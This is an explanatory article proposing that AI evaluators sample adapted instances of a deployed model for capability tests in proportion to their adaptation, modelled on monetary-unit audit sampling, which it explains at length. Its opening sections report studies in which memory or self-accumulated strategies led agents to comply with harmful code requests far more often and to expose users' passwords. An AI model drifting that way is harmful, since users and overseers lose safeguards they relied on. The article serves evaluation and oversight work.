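# Selecting AI instances for capability tests in proportion to how much they have adapted: what carries over from monetary-unit audit sampling

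## What is an adapted AI instance, and why sample instances as auditors sample invoices?

An adapted instance is a copy of a deployed AI system whose behaviour depends on its own accumulated memory, interactions or fine-tuning. The copies start as the same base model, meaning the model as its developer released it, and diverge with use. For example, one might spend a year on a law firm's contracts and another on a student's programming homework. A fleet is all the adapted instances that an operator runs from the same base model. The operator or an outside evaluator may want to know whether instances in the fleet have gained abilities that the base model lacked, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, but a large fleet has too many instances to test them all.

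Financial auditors work under the same constraint. A company may book a hundred thousand invoices in a year, and the audit team has time to check perhaps a hundred. Auditors often choose them by monetary-unit sampling, a kind of random selection in which a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. An evaluator could use the same method with the amount of adaptation in place of money, so that a heavily adapted instance would be more likely to be tested than one that has barely been used.

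### How copies of one model come to differ

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most software agents, computes its answers from its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and from the prompt, which is the text supplied with each request. If the weights stay fixed and nothing carries over between requests, every copy gives the same spread of answers to the same question, regardless of who asks or when. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues say in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that current testing assumes this, and they argue that the assumption no longer holds. They grade systems by where the adaptation is stored: in the running text of one session, which is lost when the session ends; in an external store that lasts from session to session; or in the weights.

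Text memory is the most familiar case. The system keeps notes on earlier conversations and places the relevant ones in the prompt. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes ChatGPT's memory feature, gives the example of a user who asks what to buy for automatic flash metering underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list, but with memory it names a trigger that fits the user's camera and housing and works with one of the two kinds of flash the user owns. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that also summarise, overwrite and delete their notes, so an error in one summary can pass into the next.

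An instance can also store procedures. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent writes scripts while working on one task and keeps them for later tasks. With the scripts installed, it completed three new tasks in 7% to 30% fewer steps, and a stored fighting skill let it reach a milestone it otherwise could not.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. Retraining a whole model for each customer would cost too much, so providers commonly train a small add-on and leave the base weights unchanged. The usual add-on is a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that modify what the base weights compute. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts the typical size at around 1% of the model and describes servers that hold thousands of adapters for one base model. A bank's copy might use an adapter trained on its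 support transcripts, while a publisher's copy on the same machine uses one trained on its house style. Some designs give each person a separate adapter. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) projects that one such design would need about 22 gigabytes of storage for 1,024 users, or about 22 megabytes each.

These forms differ in how easily an outsider can inspect them. An evaluator can read, copy or delete a stored note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that once training has spread an experience across the weights, its scope is hard to locate and the experience is much harder to remove.

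Adaptation volume is the amount of material that has shaped an instance. An operator can measure it in interactions, tokens (words or pieces of words), stored memory or training updates. These measures can differ widely, since two years of conversation may produce only a page of stored notes, and the choice among them matters a lot.

Some systems that learn have no fleet in this sense. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that an operator can pool what the system learns from all users into one store or one set of weights. The copies then change together, and a test of one covers the rest. Sampling becomes useful when each copy adapts separately.

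### Why a test of the base model leaves the question open

Developers test a base model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Evaluators compare its score on a fixed test with a capability threshold, which is a score set in advance above which they treat the ability as serious enough to act on. An instance that scores above the threshold is called an exceedance. Even if the base model scores well below the threshold, its instances may still score above it.

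A model's capabilities can change even when its weights do not. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of several leading models and let each one improve only by revising a store of tools, strategies and notes. In each of the 20 rounds of a chess run, a model played 16 training games, studied the results and rewrote its store. In separate test games, whose results never reached the model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 37.5% of the available points at the start and averaged 73.3% over the last five checkpoints. On a small Go board it went from 20% to 80%. A release test that cleared models scoring below 50% would have cleared this one, although the adapted instance later scored far above that threshold with the same weights.

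Other models hardly changed under the same regime, and a few got worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from near zero to 36.9% at chess but got worse at NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. Claude Opus 5 improved a great deal at Go until a faulty tool written in the last round sharply lowered its score. An instance can therefore score higher or lower than its base model.

Board games are very different from weapons design, and these gains came from deliberate practice with feedback, which ordinary use may not supply. But the effect also appears outside games. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent that accumulated folders of code and instructions, again without parameter updates, beat a static version of itself by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and by 20.8 on HLE, a set of expert-level exam questions.

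A score can also jump without any new ability. A base model may know how to do something harmful but refuse, and a test that counts refusals as failures will give it a low score. Adaptation can make the model refuse less often, which raises the score. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and draw strategies from them. The agent initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, and without any attack, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports a similar effect from personal memory in chatbots. In most categories of harm, agents with harmless memories complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without memory.

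These changes may not come from memory, since an instance's work may also grow riskier over time. To separate the two, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran each question twice on office assistants, once with the accumulated memory and once with none. They counted a violation only if the memoryless run was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to memory. They found such violations with innocuous histories. Their method is also practical for testing live instances because it uses a read-only snapshot, so the test doesn't change the memory.

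Learning that changes the weights gives another reason for doubt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* observes that safety training is stored in the same weights that later learning changes, with nothing to isolate it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend that developers adapt some copies in the laboratory and test those, using sandboxes that put a system through many simulated histories. This should catch the changes that typical use produces, but it is less likely to catch changes that depend on what a particular user did. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises the case of a malicious user who deliberately feeds the system poisoned data. Finding changes like these requires examining deployed instances.

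### Choosing which instances to test

The fleet may be very large. OpenAI speaks of applying memory to hundreds of millions of users. Testing even ten million instances for one hour each would take more than 1,100 years on a single machine. An operator can run tests in parallel, but the instances keep changing, so each result starts going out of date immediately. Pacchiardi and colleagues call testing after every adaptation step ideal but "infeasible". Evaluators therefore have to draw conclusions about the fleet from a small part of it.

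Random sampling starts from a list of every item in the population. Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling* gives the example of writing 100 film titles on slips of paper and drawing ten from a box, so that each film has a one in ten chance of selection. A probability sample is any sample drawn at random in which each item on the list has a known chance of selection above zero. The chances need not be equal. If the list records the size of each item, the sampler can make the chance of selection proportional to size, although Statistics Canada adds that this helps only if the sizes are accurate.

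Because each item's chance of selection is known, a sample can support conclusions about items that nobody examined. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 instances with equal chances from a large fleet and none exceeds the threshold. If 10% of the fleet exceeded it, this would happen only about once in 200 samples (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). The evaluator can therefore reasonably rule out that 10% or more of the fleet exceeds the threshold.

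If the evaluator instead picked the 50 by hand because they looked odd, a clean result would give no figure for the rest, since the way the 50 were chosen has no known relation to the instances left untested. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's version of the international sampling standard, permits auditors to select by judgment but reserves the word "statistical" for sampling that selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. Picking items without any system does not qualify, even if the auditor tries to avoid bias. Hand-picking is still useful when an investigator has a good tip, because it will find a dangerous instance faster than random selection will.

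In AI testing, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user messages uniformly at random from ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that point, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then forecast whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, forecasts from the random sample got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for forecasts from prompts selected because they had caused trouble before. A forecast of no change from the previous model did about as well overall, so the margin deserves some caution.

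### The proposal

IAASA says auditors weight a sample by value because this directs effort to the larger items and can allow a smaller sample. Larger items can be overstated by more money; for example, an invoice recorded at $10 cannot be overstated by $1 million.

The argument for sampling AI instances this way is that an instance with no adaptation is the base model, which the developer has already tested. Any departure from the tested behaviour must come from something the instance has taken in since, and an instance that has taken in very little has had little opportunity to depart. Tests of barely used copies therefore mostly repeat the release test. Evaluators should concentrate on the instances that have adapted most, as auditors concentrate on the largest amounts of money. The operator can often get the volume of adaptation from its own logs before testing, and a fixed rule converts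 that volume into a chance of selection, so the result is still a probability sample.

Sampling in proportion to tokens processed can greatly change which instances a testing budget covers. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 instances, of which 900 have processed 10,000 tokens each and 100 have processed a million each. If every instance had an equal chance of selection, a sample of 50 would include about five of the heavily used ones. But those 100 instances processed 100 million of the fleet's 109 million tokens, so if chances are proportional to tokens, about 46 of the 50 selections fall among them. Each lightly used instance still has a chance of roughly 1 in 220.

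Some evidence supports the proposal. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents with access to a user's files and passwords. In all seven combinations of model and platform, these agents exposed the passwords more often the longer their memory was. But with a memory design that favoured recent entries, the office assistants' results barely changed with the amount of history.

Applying this audit method to AI instances is still a proposal, and no published testing programme appears to select adapted instances in proportion to their adaptation. The closest practice is that of Williams and colleagues, who gave every user message an equal chance of selection. A conversation with forty messages therefore had forty times the chance of a conversation with one, just as giving every dollar an equal chance favours large invoices. But they tested a new model's next reply to an old conversation, not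 long-lived instances with their own memories and tools.

Whether monetary-unit sampling carries over to AI instances depends on whether the volume of adaptation predicts the change that matters, and whether changes of that kind add up. A million tokens of conversation about recipes may leave an instance exactly as dangerous as its base model, while one stored script may make it more dangerous. Invoice errors add up. If one invoice is overstated by $300 and another by $200, the total misstatement is $500, and the audit is about that total. But two instances that each score 30 on a test of hacking skill are not equivalent to one that scores 60, and it is far from clear what the total capability of a fleet would measure.

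## How does monetary-unit sampling choose items and reach a conclusion?

Monetary-unit sampling (MUS) gives an upper limit on how much an account could be overstated. The auditor checks a few dozen items and concludes, for example, that the total overstatement is at most €50,000, with 95% confidence. The auditor accepts the account if this upper limit is no higher than the misstatement the auditor can tolerate.

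### The problem of the clean sample

Kenneth Stringer began studying statistical sampling for the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells in the late 1950s. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the field from the late 1980s, explains that sampling is difficult because most accounting records are correct. Across 55 sets of accounts receivable (money that customers owe), the median error rate was 2.4% of items. At that rate, a random sample of 100 items contains two or three errors on average, and about one sample in eleven contains none.

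Ordinary survey statistics work badly for such samples. The usual method takes the average error in the sample and adds a margin based on how much the errors vary. In a sample without errors both numbers are zero, so the method puts the total error at exactly zero, with no uncertainty, even though the auditor has checked only 100 items out of perhaps 100,000. The auditor could instead estimate the average correct value of an item and multiply by the number of items, but the result would depend on which items were sampled, even if none of them contained an error. Stringer objected in 1963 that "all samples which include no errors should result in identical evaluations".

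Samples with one or two errors are hardly safer. The survey reports a calculation for samples of 100 items from an account in which 1% of items are overstated. The true total lay above the supposed 95% interval 48.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

Stringer developed an alternative with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it to the American Statistical Association in 1963. Van Heerden had devised a similar procedure in 1961, but American accountants were slow to hear of it. The method samples money instead of items. The auditor treats an account of €1,000,000 as a population of one million individual euros and asks what share of them is false. Statisticians could already calculate limits for such a proportion, even when the sample contained no false euros.

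Current standards allow the method without requiring it. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates US company audits, accepts both statistical and nonstatistical sampling. In either case the auditor must project the errors in the sample to the full set of items it was drawn from and consider the risk that the sample leads to a wrong conclusion. For audits of the EU's regional, social and other funds, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) offers national audit authorities two ready-made statistical methods, simple random sampling and an "MUS standard approach", though they may use others.

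### Setting the sample size

The auditor first sets the tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error the account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. Suppose a company records receivables of €1,000,000 and the auditor sets tolerable misstatement at €50,000, or 5% of the recorded amount. The auditor also chooses a confidence level, here 95%, which means accepting a 5% risk of passing an account whose misstatement has reached €50,000.

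The sample must be large enough that a clean result would be rare in an account as bad as that. If 5% of the euros are false, n independent draws are all sound with probability 0.95^n. Auditors usually replace this with the Poisson approximation e^(−0.05n), which is easier to tabulate. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives 0.05n = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, which auditors round to 3.00. This number is the Poisson factor for zero errors at 95% confidence, and it leads to a general rule:

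Sample size = book value × Poisson factor ÷ tolerable misstatement

The sample size here is €1,000,000 × 3.00 ÷ €50,000 = 60. The number of invoices does not affect this, so the auditor would draw 60 euros whether the account held 2,000 invoices or 200,000. Halving the tolerable misstatement to €25,000 would double the sample to 120.

The sampling interval, J, is the distance between selected euros and equals the book value divided by the sample size. In the example, J = €1,000,000 ÷ 60 = €16,667.

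In a sample planned this way, a single false euro pushes the upper limit above €50,000. Suppose 1% of the euros are false, or €10,000, a fifth of what the auditor can tolerate. The chance that at least one of them turns up among 60 draws is still 45% (1 − 0.99^60), so the auditor would fail to accept an acceptable account almost half the time. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to consider the expected size and frequency of misstatements when they set the sample size. An auditor who expects a few errors should draw more than 60.

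### Selecting the invoices

The auditor lists the invoices with a running total of their recorded values, picks a random starting point between 1 and 16,667, and then takes every 16,667th euro. If the starting point is 9,000, the selected euros are the 9,000th, the 25,667th, the 42,334th and so on. The auditor examines the whole invoice in which each selected euro falls. The first six invoices on the list might look like this:

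| Invoice | Recorded value | Euros it covers | Selected euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500 | 1–500 | none |
| B | €7,200 | 501–7,700 | none |
| C | €3,100 | 7,701–10,800 | 9,000th |
| D | €20,000 | 10,801–30,800 | 25,667th |
| E | €1,500 | 30,801–32,300 | none |
| F | €12,000 | 32,301–44,300 | 42,334th |

An invoice's chance of selection is its recorded value divided by the sampling interval. Invoice A has a 3% chance (500 ÷ 16,667) and invoice F a 72% chance, while an invoice recorded at zero has no chance. Invoice D is larger than the interval, so every starting point selects it. An item at least as large as the interval is called a certainty item.

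Auditors evaluate certainty items separately because they know the exact errors in them. Under the EU regulation, the audit authority removes these items first and calculates a new interval from the remaining expenditure. The new interval is usually a little shorter, so a few more items can become certainty items.

*AS 2315* calls for auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify relying on a sample, such as one whose misstatement could reach the tolerable amount by itself. MUS automatically selects items that large. The interval in the example is a third of tolerable misstatement, so an invoice of €50,000 would always be selected.

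Instead of taking euros at a fixed interval, the auditor can draw 60 random numbers between 1 and 1,000,000 independently. This method matches the reasoning behind the sample size most closely, but two draws may land in the same invoice, and the draws may miss a large invoice. All 60 draws would miss invoice D 30% of the time (0.98^60), so the auditor has to set it aside beforehand.

A compromise is to divide the running total into 60 cells of 16,667 euros and pick one euro at random within each. The sample then covers the whole list with irregular spacing, but neighbouring selections can lie almost two intervals apart. If invoice D had half its value in one cell and half in the next, the sample would miss it 16% of the time, so the auditor should set it aside here too.

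Irregular spacing helps when the list has a repeating pattern. Suppose 60 branches each post invoices worth exactly one interval, in the same order, and the last €1,000 of each branch's invoices is fictitious. The account is overstated by €60,000, which is more than the auditor can tolerate. With a fixed interval, every selection lands at the same position within a branch's block. There is a 94% chance that this position is in the genuine part, in which case the auditor sees 60 sound invoices and accepts the account, and a 6% chance that every selection is fictitious. With independent draws or cells, the chance of a clean sample would be only about 2.4% (0.94^60).

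Real lists seldom repeat so exactly, but weaker patterns cause similar, milder problems. The auditor can avoid them by shuffling the list before applying a fixed interval, as Berger, Chiodini and Zenga did in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (2020). Some orderings are useful, though. If the list is in date order and has no cycle, a fixed interval spreads the sample evenly over the year.

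### From errors to a conclusion

The auditor then finds the correct amount of each selected invoice, for example by writing to the customer. An invoice's taint is the fraction of its recorded value that is misstated. If invoice A had been selected and its correct value were €300 instead of €500, its taint would be 200 ÷ 500, or 40%.

Each selected euro represents the 16,667 euros of one interval, so a 40% taint projects to 0.4 × €16,667 = €6,667. Dividing the €200 error by its invoice's 3% chance of selection gives the same figure, so the estimate counts the error about 33 times. A €5,000 invoice that should have been €3,000 would also project to €6,667, because its error is ten times as large but it was also ten times as likely to be selected.

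Certainty items need no projection. If the auditor finds that invoice D is overstated by €2,000, they add that amount to both the projected misstatement and the upper limit.

If all 60 selections are sound, the upper limit is 3.00 × €16,667 = €50,000. The auditor chose the sample size to make this limit equal tolerable misstatement, and can therefore accept the account. If one selection has a 40% taint, the upper limit rises to about €61,600, and the auditor cannot accept the account on this evidence. The limit rises by more than the €6,667 projection because finding one error also makes it plausible that more remain undetected.

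The best estimate of the misstatement is only €6,667, but the sample is too small to rule out a misstatement of more than €50,000. With 74 selections instead of 60, the same single taint would have put the upper limit just under €50,000.

An invoice with missing paperwork can have a larger effect. *AS 2315* lets the auditor leave such an item unexamined only if treating it as misstated would not change the conclusion. In this example, counting it as a 100% taint would raise the limit to about €79,100, so the auditor would have to find other evidence about it.

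After an unfavourable result, the auditor may examine more items or ask the company to correct the account. The PCAOB also expects the auditor to investigate the cause, since one fraudulent invoice has wider implications than one typing mistake. But extending the sample until the limit is low enough gives the auditor several chances to accept a bad account, so the overall risk exceeds 5%. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) develops limits that remain valid however often the auditor checks them. The method also uses the fact, which requires no probability theory, that the misstated share of an account cannot exceed the misstated share already found plus the share of value not yet examined.

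### The Stringer bound

The figure of €61,600 comes from the formula that Stringer introduced. It arranges the taints in the sample from the largest, t₁, to the smallest, tₘ:

Upper limit = BV × [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)t₁ + (u₂ − u₁)t₂ + … + (uₘ − uₘ₋₁)tₘ]

BV is the recorded total from which the auditor drew the sample. Each uᵢ is the upper confidence limit on the share of false euros when a sample of n contains i false ones. At 95% confidence, it is the share at which a sample would contain i or fewer false euros exactly 5% of the time:

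Σ C(n,k) uᵢ^k (1 − uᵢ)^(n−k) = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to i

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k euros out of n. For i = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − u₀)^n = 0.05, so u₀ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The Poisson approximation gives u₀ = 3.00/n, u₁ = 4.74/n and u₂ = 6.30/n.

The first term, u₀, is the error that a clean sample would not rule out. It allows for false euros that the sample missed and treats each as wholly false, even if every taint in the sample is small. This assumption is cautious but not absurd, because 100% overstatements are fairly common among receivables. They occur whenever a customer has paid in full and nobody has recorded the payment.

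Each later term allows for one detected error. A wholly false euro would raise the limit from uᵢ₋₁ to uᵢ, and the formula adds only the tainted fraction of that increase. If every taint were 100%, the total would be uₘ, the ordinary limit for a proportion.

The order of the taints matters because the steps between Poisson factors get smaller. The first three are 1.75, 1.55 and 1.46. Matching the largest taint with the largest step gives the highest total, so the formula is conservative. For one 40% taint, the limit is (2.996 + 0.4 × 1.748) × €16,667, or about €61,600. A second taint of 10% would add 0.1 × 1.55 × €16,667, or about €2,600.

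### How cautious the bound is

Each term of the formula is easy to understand, but showing that the total is a valid 95% limit is much harder. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* states that nobody had satisfactorily explained the formula. Auditors came to trust it because of simulations, in which a researcher builds an account with known errors, draws many samples, and calculates the proportion for which the upper limit is at least the true total error. This proportion is the bound's coverage, which should be at least 95% for a 95% limit.

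Berger and colleagues drew 1,000 samples in each of many scenarios. Where all the errors were overstatements, the Stringer bound covered the true total at least 97.5% of the time in every scenario but one. In that scenario, coverage was 94.4%, which chance could explain. A version adjusted for accounts that also contain understated items did much worse, with coverage as low as 68%.

The bound achieves this reliability but can be far too high. Berger and colleagues compared the average bound with the 95th percentile of the projected totals. The bound was 3.89 times as large with samples of 100, errors in 2% of items and taints between 10% and 30%. It was only 1.08 times as large with samples of 500, errors in 10% of items and taints between 50% and 70%.

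The u₀ term explains most of the difference. In the first case, only about 0.4% of the account's value is misstated (2% of items with an average taint of 20%). But even a clean sample of 100 gives an upper limit of 2.95%, because the formula treats any misstated item the sample missed as wholly false. Auditors who use this formula will therefore sometimes reject good accounts, and their clients will pay for the extra work.

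Statisticians have proposed many tighter limits. In the survey's calculation for a sample of 100 with one 25% taint, the Stringer bound is 3.38% of book value, and a method based on the multinomial distribution gives 2.99%. The true confidence level of the multinomial method is also unknown. Bayesian methods can give lower limits by using the auditor's prior expectations about errors. One gives 1.18% for a clean sample of 100, compared with Stringer's 2.95%, but the result depends on those expectations.

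Berger and colleagues favour a method called empirical likelihood. Its coverage was usually closer to 95% than the Stringer bound's, though it fell to about 86% in some scenarios with few errors. It also gives no limit for a sample without errors, which is the case Stringer and Stephan set out to solve.

### What is proved

There seems to be no published proof that the Stringer bound has at least its stated coverage for every sample size and pattern of taints. *Modified Stringer bounds* (2000) describes it as a "common belief" among auditors that the bound always reaches that coverage. The 1990s proofs that Berger and colleagues cite apply to large samples, where the bound is conservative.

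The overstatement of an account equals its book value times the average taint per euro, so the auditor needs an upper limit for the average of numbers between 0 and 1. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) proposed an alternative way to calculate one in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, and a proof became available in 2026. The auditor adds a single 1 to the list of n taints, including the zeros. The n + 1 numbers then get random weights that sum to one, with every combination of weights equally likely, and the auditor computes the weighted average. After repeating this many times with new weights, the auditor takes the 95th percentile of the averages as the upper limit. The added 1 allows for taints worse than any in the sample.

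Learned-Miller and Thomas conjectured but could not prove that the limit always works, and later learned that Norbert Gaffke had proposed much the same idea in 2005. Vlassis and Thomas proved Gaffke's conjecture in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (2026). In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026), Ming, Ramdas and colleagues explain that for yes-or-no data the method gives the standard exact limits for a proportion. For a clean sample, the limit therefore equals the Stringer bound with exact binomial values.

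The methods differ once errors appear. For the example account with 60 selections, the upper limits are:

| Method | No errors | One 40% taint |
|---|---|---|
| Stringer bound, Poisson factors | €50,000 | €61,600 |
| Stringer bound, exact binomial values | €48,700 | €59,900 |
| Gaffke's limit | €48,700 | €56,700 |

The auditor still cannot accept the account with one taint, but Gaffke's limit is about €3,200 lower than the exact Stringer bound and is supported by a proof. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides software that computes the limit in under a millisecond. Abraham also found that the two-sided version was the narrowest of the published intervals that kept their stated coverage in samples of up to 30, though the comparison did not include the Stringer bound.

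The proof assumes independent observations. Drawing each euro independently satisfies this, but taking every 16,667th euro does not, because the starting point fixes all the other selections. If an auditor uses a fixed interval on a shuffled list, both bounds hold only approximately.

### The EU's standard approach

The MUS standard approach in the EU regulation selects items in the same way but goes back to the normal distribution for the sample size and the upper limit. The sample size is:

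n = (z × BV × σᵣ ÷ (TE − AE))²

TE is the tolerable error, which may not exceed 2% of total expenditure, and AE is the error the auditor anticipates. σᵣ is the standard deviation of the taints, which the regulation calls error rates. The auditor estimates AE and σᵣ from earlier audits, a pilot sample or professional judgment. The multiplier z depends on the confidence level, and 1.645 gives a one-sided limit at 95%. The European Commission lets authorities use a confidence level as low as 60% when they have found a programme's control systems highly reliable, but requires at least 90% when reliability is low.

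The two approaches can require very different sample sizes. For an account of €1,000,000 with a tolerable error of 2%, the Poisson rule requires 150 selections even if the auditor expects no errors. The EU formula requires 41 with an anticipated error of €6,667 and a standard deviation of 0.0516, both taken from the sample with one 40% taint.

Its upper limit is the projected error plus a margin of z × BV × sᵣ ÷ √n, where sᵣ is the standard deviation of the sample's taints. For 60 selections with one 40% taint, the margin is about €11,000 and the upper limit about €17,600, compared with €61,600 from the Stringer bound. If the sample contains no errors, sᵣ is zero and so is the upper limit, the result Stringer objected to in 1963.

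The regulation requires a sample of at least 30 units, although authorities may cap it at 50 for programmes whose control systems have good ratings. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017) also described a "conservative approach" to MUS, which is not among the 2023 regulation's ready-made methods.

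## Why does weighting by value work for money?

Weighting by value works for money because misstatements add up to a total that matters, no overstatement can exceed the recorded value of its item, the auditor knows every recorded value before sampling, and the auditor sets the tolerable misstatement in the same currency. Estimates would also be more precise if larger invoices contained proportionally larger errors. The evidence that they do is mixed, but the upper limit on misstatement that auditors rely on does not depend on this.

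### The four conditions

The total overstatement of an account is the sum of the overstatements of its items:

D = Σ TᵢYᵢ, summed over all items

Lenders and investors rely on an account's total and care little which invoices contain the error. A manager who wants to add €60,000 of fictitious sales can book one invoice for the full amount or sixty invoices of €1,000. Either way, the account contains 60,000 false euros, so a randomly drawn euro has the same chance of being false.

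An item normally can't be overstated by more than its recorded value. If an invoice recorded at $1,000 turns out to be worthless, the overstatement is $1,000, so the taint is at most 1. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), published for audits of federal agencies, makes this limit a condition for using MUS. The exception is an item whose correct value is negative. If the books show a customer owing €100 but the company actually owes the customer €50, the overstatement is €150.

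The auditor also needs the recorded value of every item in advance, because these values determine the chances of selection. GAO rules out MUS where auditors lack them. It also expects auditors to check that the list is complete and agrees with the balance in the accounts, since otherwise their conclusions apply only to the list. Recorded value has the further advantage of already including the error the auditor is looking for. Adding a false €10,000 to an invoice increases its size measure by the same amount, which raises its chance of selection.

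Finally, the limit on acceptable error has to be in the same unit as the weights. A tolerable misstatement of €50,000 in an account of €1,000,000 is 5% of the euros, so auditors can test it directly with a sample of euros. They could not test a limit on the number of wrong invoices this way, because four fictitious invoices of €12,500 and 500 fictitious invoices of €100 both make 5% of the euros false. When auditors want to know how often staff skip a required approval, they count transactions instead of euros.

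GAO adds that MUS suits accounts in which the auditor expects little misstatement, but this affects the method's efficiency, not its validity. GAO's auditors use MUS when they expect no more than 10% of the sampling units to contain misstatements. Above 30%, they use classical variables sampling, which estimates the total from the average and spread of the sampled amounts, as ordinary surveys do. Between 10% and 30%, they decide case by case.

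### When weighting makes an estimate more precise

Survey statisticians sample in proportion to size because it can make their estimates more precise. Suppose a sampler wants the total τ of some quantity y over N items, and makes n independent draws in which item i has probability pᵢ of selection each time. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a set of course notes, gives the estimator named after Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz:

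Estimated total = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ, summed over the n draws

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the unequal chances. An item with a high probability turns up often but counts for less each time, so the estimate is right on average: the expected result of one draw is Σ pᵢ × (yᵢ/pᵢ) = Σ yᵢ = τ. The variance measures how far estimates scatter around that average:

Variance = (1/n) × Σ pᵢ(yᵢ/pᵢ − τ)², summed over all N items

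If the probabilities are exactly proportional to y, then pᵢ = yᵢ/τ and every ratio yᵢ/pᵢ equals τ. Every term in the sum is then zero, so the variance is zero and a single draw would give the exact total. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing every yᵢ beforehand, but using a known size that is roughly proportional to y gets close to this result.

Penn State illustrates the estimator with three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in total. The sampler makes two draws with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Selecting the first farm gives 11 ÷ 0.3 = 36.7, and the others give 30 and 50, so every possible estimate lies between 30 and 50. The variance is 34.67, a standard deviation of about 6 units. With equal chances, the three ratios would be 33, 18 and 75, and the variance would be 291. With probabilities of 11/42, 6/42 and 25/42, the variance would be zero.

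Poorly chosen weights can make an estimate less precise than no weighting at all. If the sampler gave the farms probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the variance would rise to about 862, because the farm with most of the wheat would be the least likely to be selected. Penn State advises against weighting by size when the quantity being measured is unrelated to size. A textbook chapter with the same title, *Unequal probability sampling*, adds that the best weights for one variable may be far from the best for another, which is a major problem for surveys that measure several variables.

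An auditor wants to estimate the total overstatement. Under MUS, the probability of drawing item i is its share of the total book value, Yᵢ/Y, so each draw estimates the total overstatement as Y × Tᵢ, the total book value times the item's taint. The variance of this estimate is zero only if every item has the same taint, which is not the case in real accounts, where most taints are zero and some are 1.

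Take an account with three invoices of €1,000, €3,000 and €6,000 and a total overstatement of €1,000. The precision of an estimate from a single draw depends on where the overstatement lies:

| Location of the €1,000 overstatement | Standard deviation, chances proportional to value | Standard deviation, equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of every invoice | €0 | €616 |
| All in the €6,000 invoice | €816 | €1,414 |
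| All in the €1,000 invoice | €3,000 | €1,414 |

Weighting by value does better in the first two cases and much worse in the third, where the smallest invoice is entirely fictitious. If small invoices often contained large overstatements, auditors who wanted only a precise estimate would do better to give every invoice an equal chance of selection.

### Are larger items worse?

The best-known evidence comes from Johnson, Leitch and Neter (1981), who studied audits by one large accounting firm and found a median error rate of 2.4% for receivables. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that the median was 15.4% in 26 audits of inventory, meaning goods in stock. The rates varied widely, with the middle half of audits ranging from 0.4% to 8.9% for receivables and from 7.3% to 39.9% for inventory.

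Larger items were more likely to contain an error, but when an error occurred, its average size did not grow with the item's value. Taints (errors as a fraction of the item's value) therefore tended to be smaller in larger items. Errors in larger items did vary more in size, which is some reason to sample those items more heavily.

The same researchers later recalculated the error rates per dollar, counting every dollar in an item with an error. The medians rose to 4.0% for receivables and 18.6% for inventory, because larger items were wrong more often. At the median receivables rates, 60 random invoices would include at least one error 77% of the time, compared with 91% for 60 random dollars. Weighting by value therefore finds more errors, although many are small relative to their invoices.

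Another study of data from the same firm reached nearly the opposite result. According to the National Academies' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, Ramage, Krieger and Spero (1979) found that error size grew roughly in proportion to recorded value, while the error rate did not change systematically with it. If so, the average error per euro is about the same in small and large items, which is close to ideal for weighting by value. Johnson and colleagues found no strong linear relation between error and value in the 20 audits they examined.

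Under either explanation, a larger item contains more error on average, because it is wrong more often or because its errors are bigger. Whether the increase is proportional to value is unclear. Johnson and colleagues chose data sets with many errors so that they could see the shape of the distribution, and these may not represent typical accounts. A practising auditor who commented on the 1979 study also warned that relying on one firm's records could bias it. An auditor who can predict each item's error well could weight by the prediction instead, as *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* proposes.

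### What the ceiling guarantees

Auditors can use MUS without settling this question because the ceiling prevents a large overstatement from having a tiny chance of selection. An overstatement of €5,000 must be in an invoice recorded at €5,000 or more, which has at least a 30% chance of selection with the earlier sampling interval of €16,667. An overstatement of €16,667 or more is always in a certainty item.

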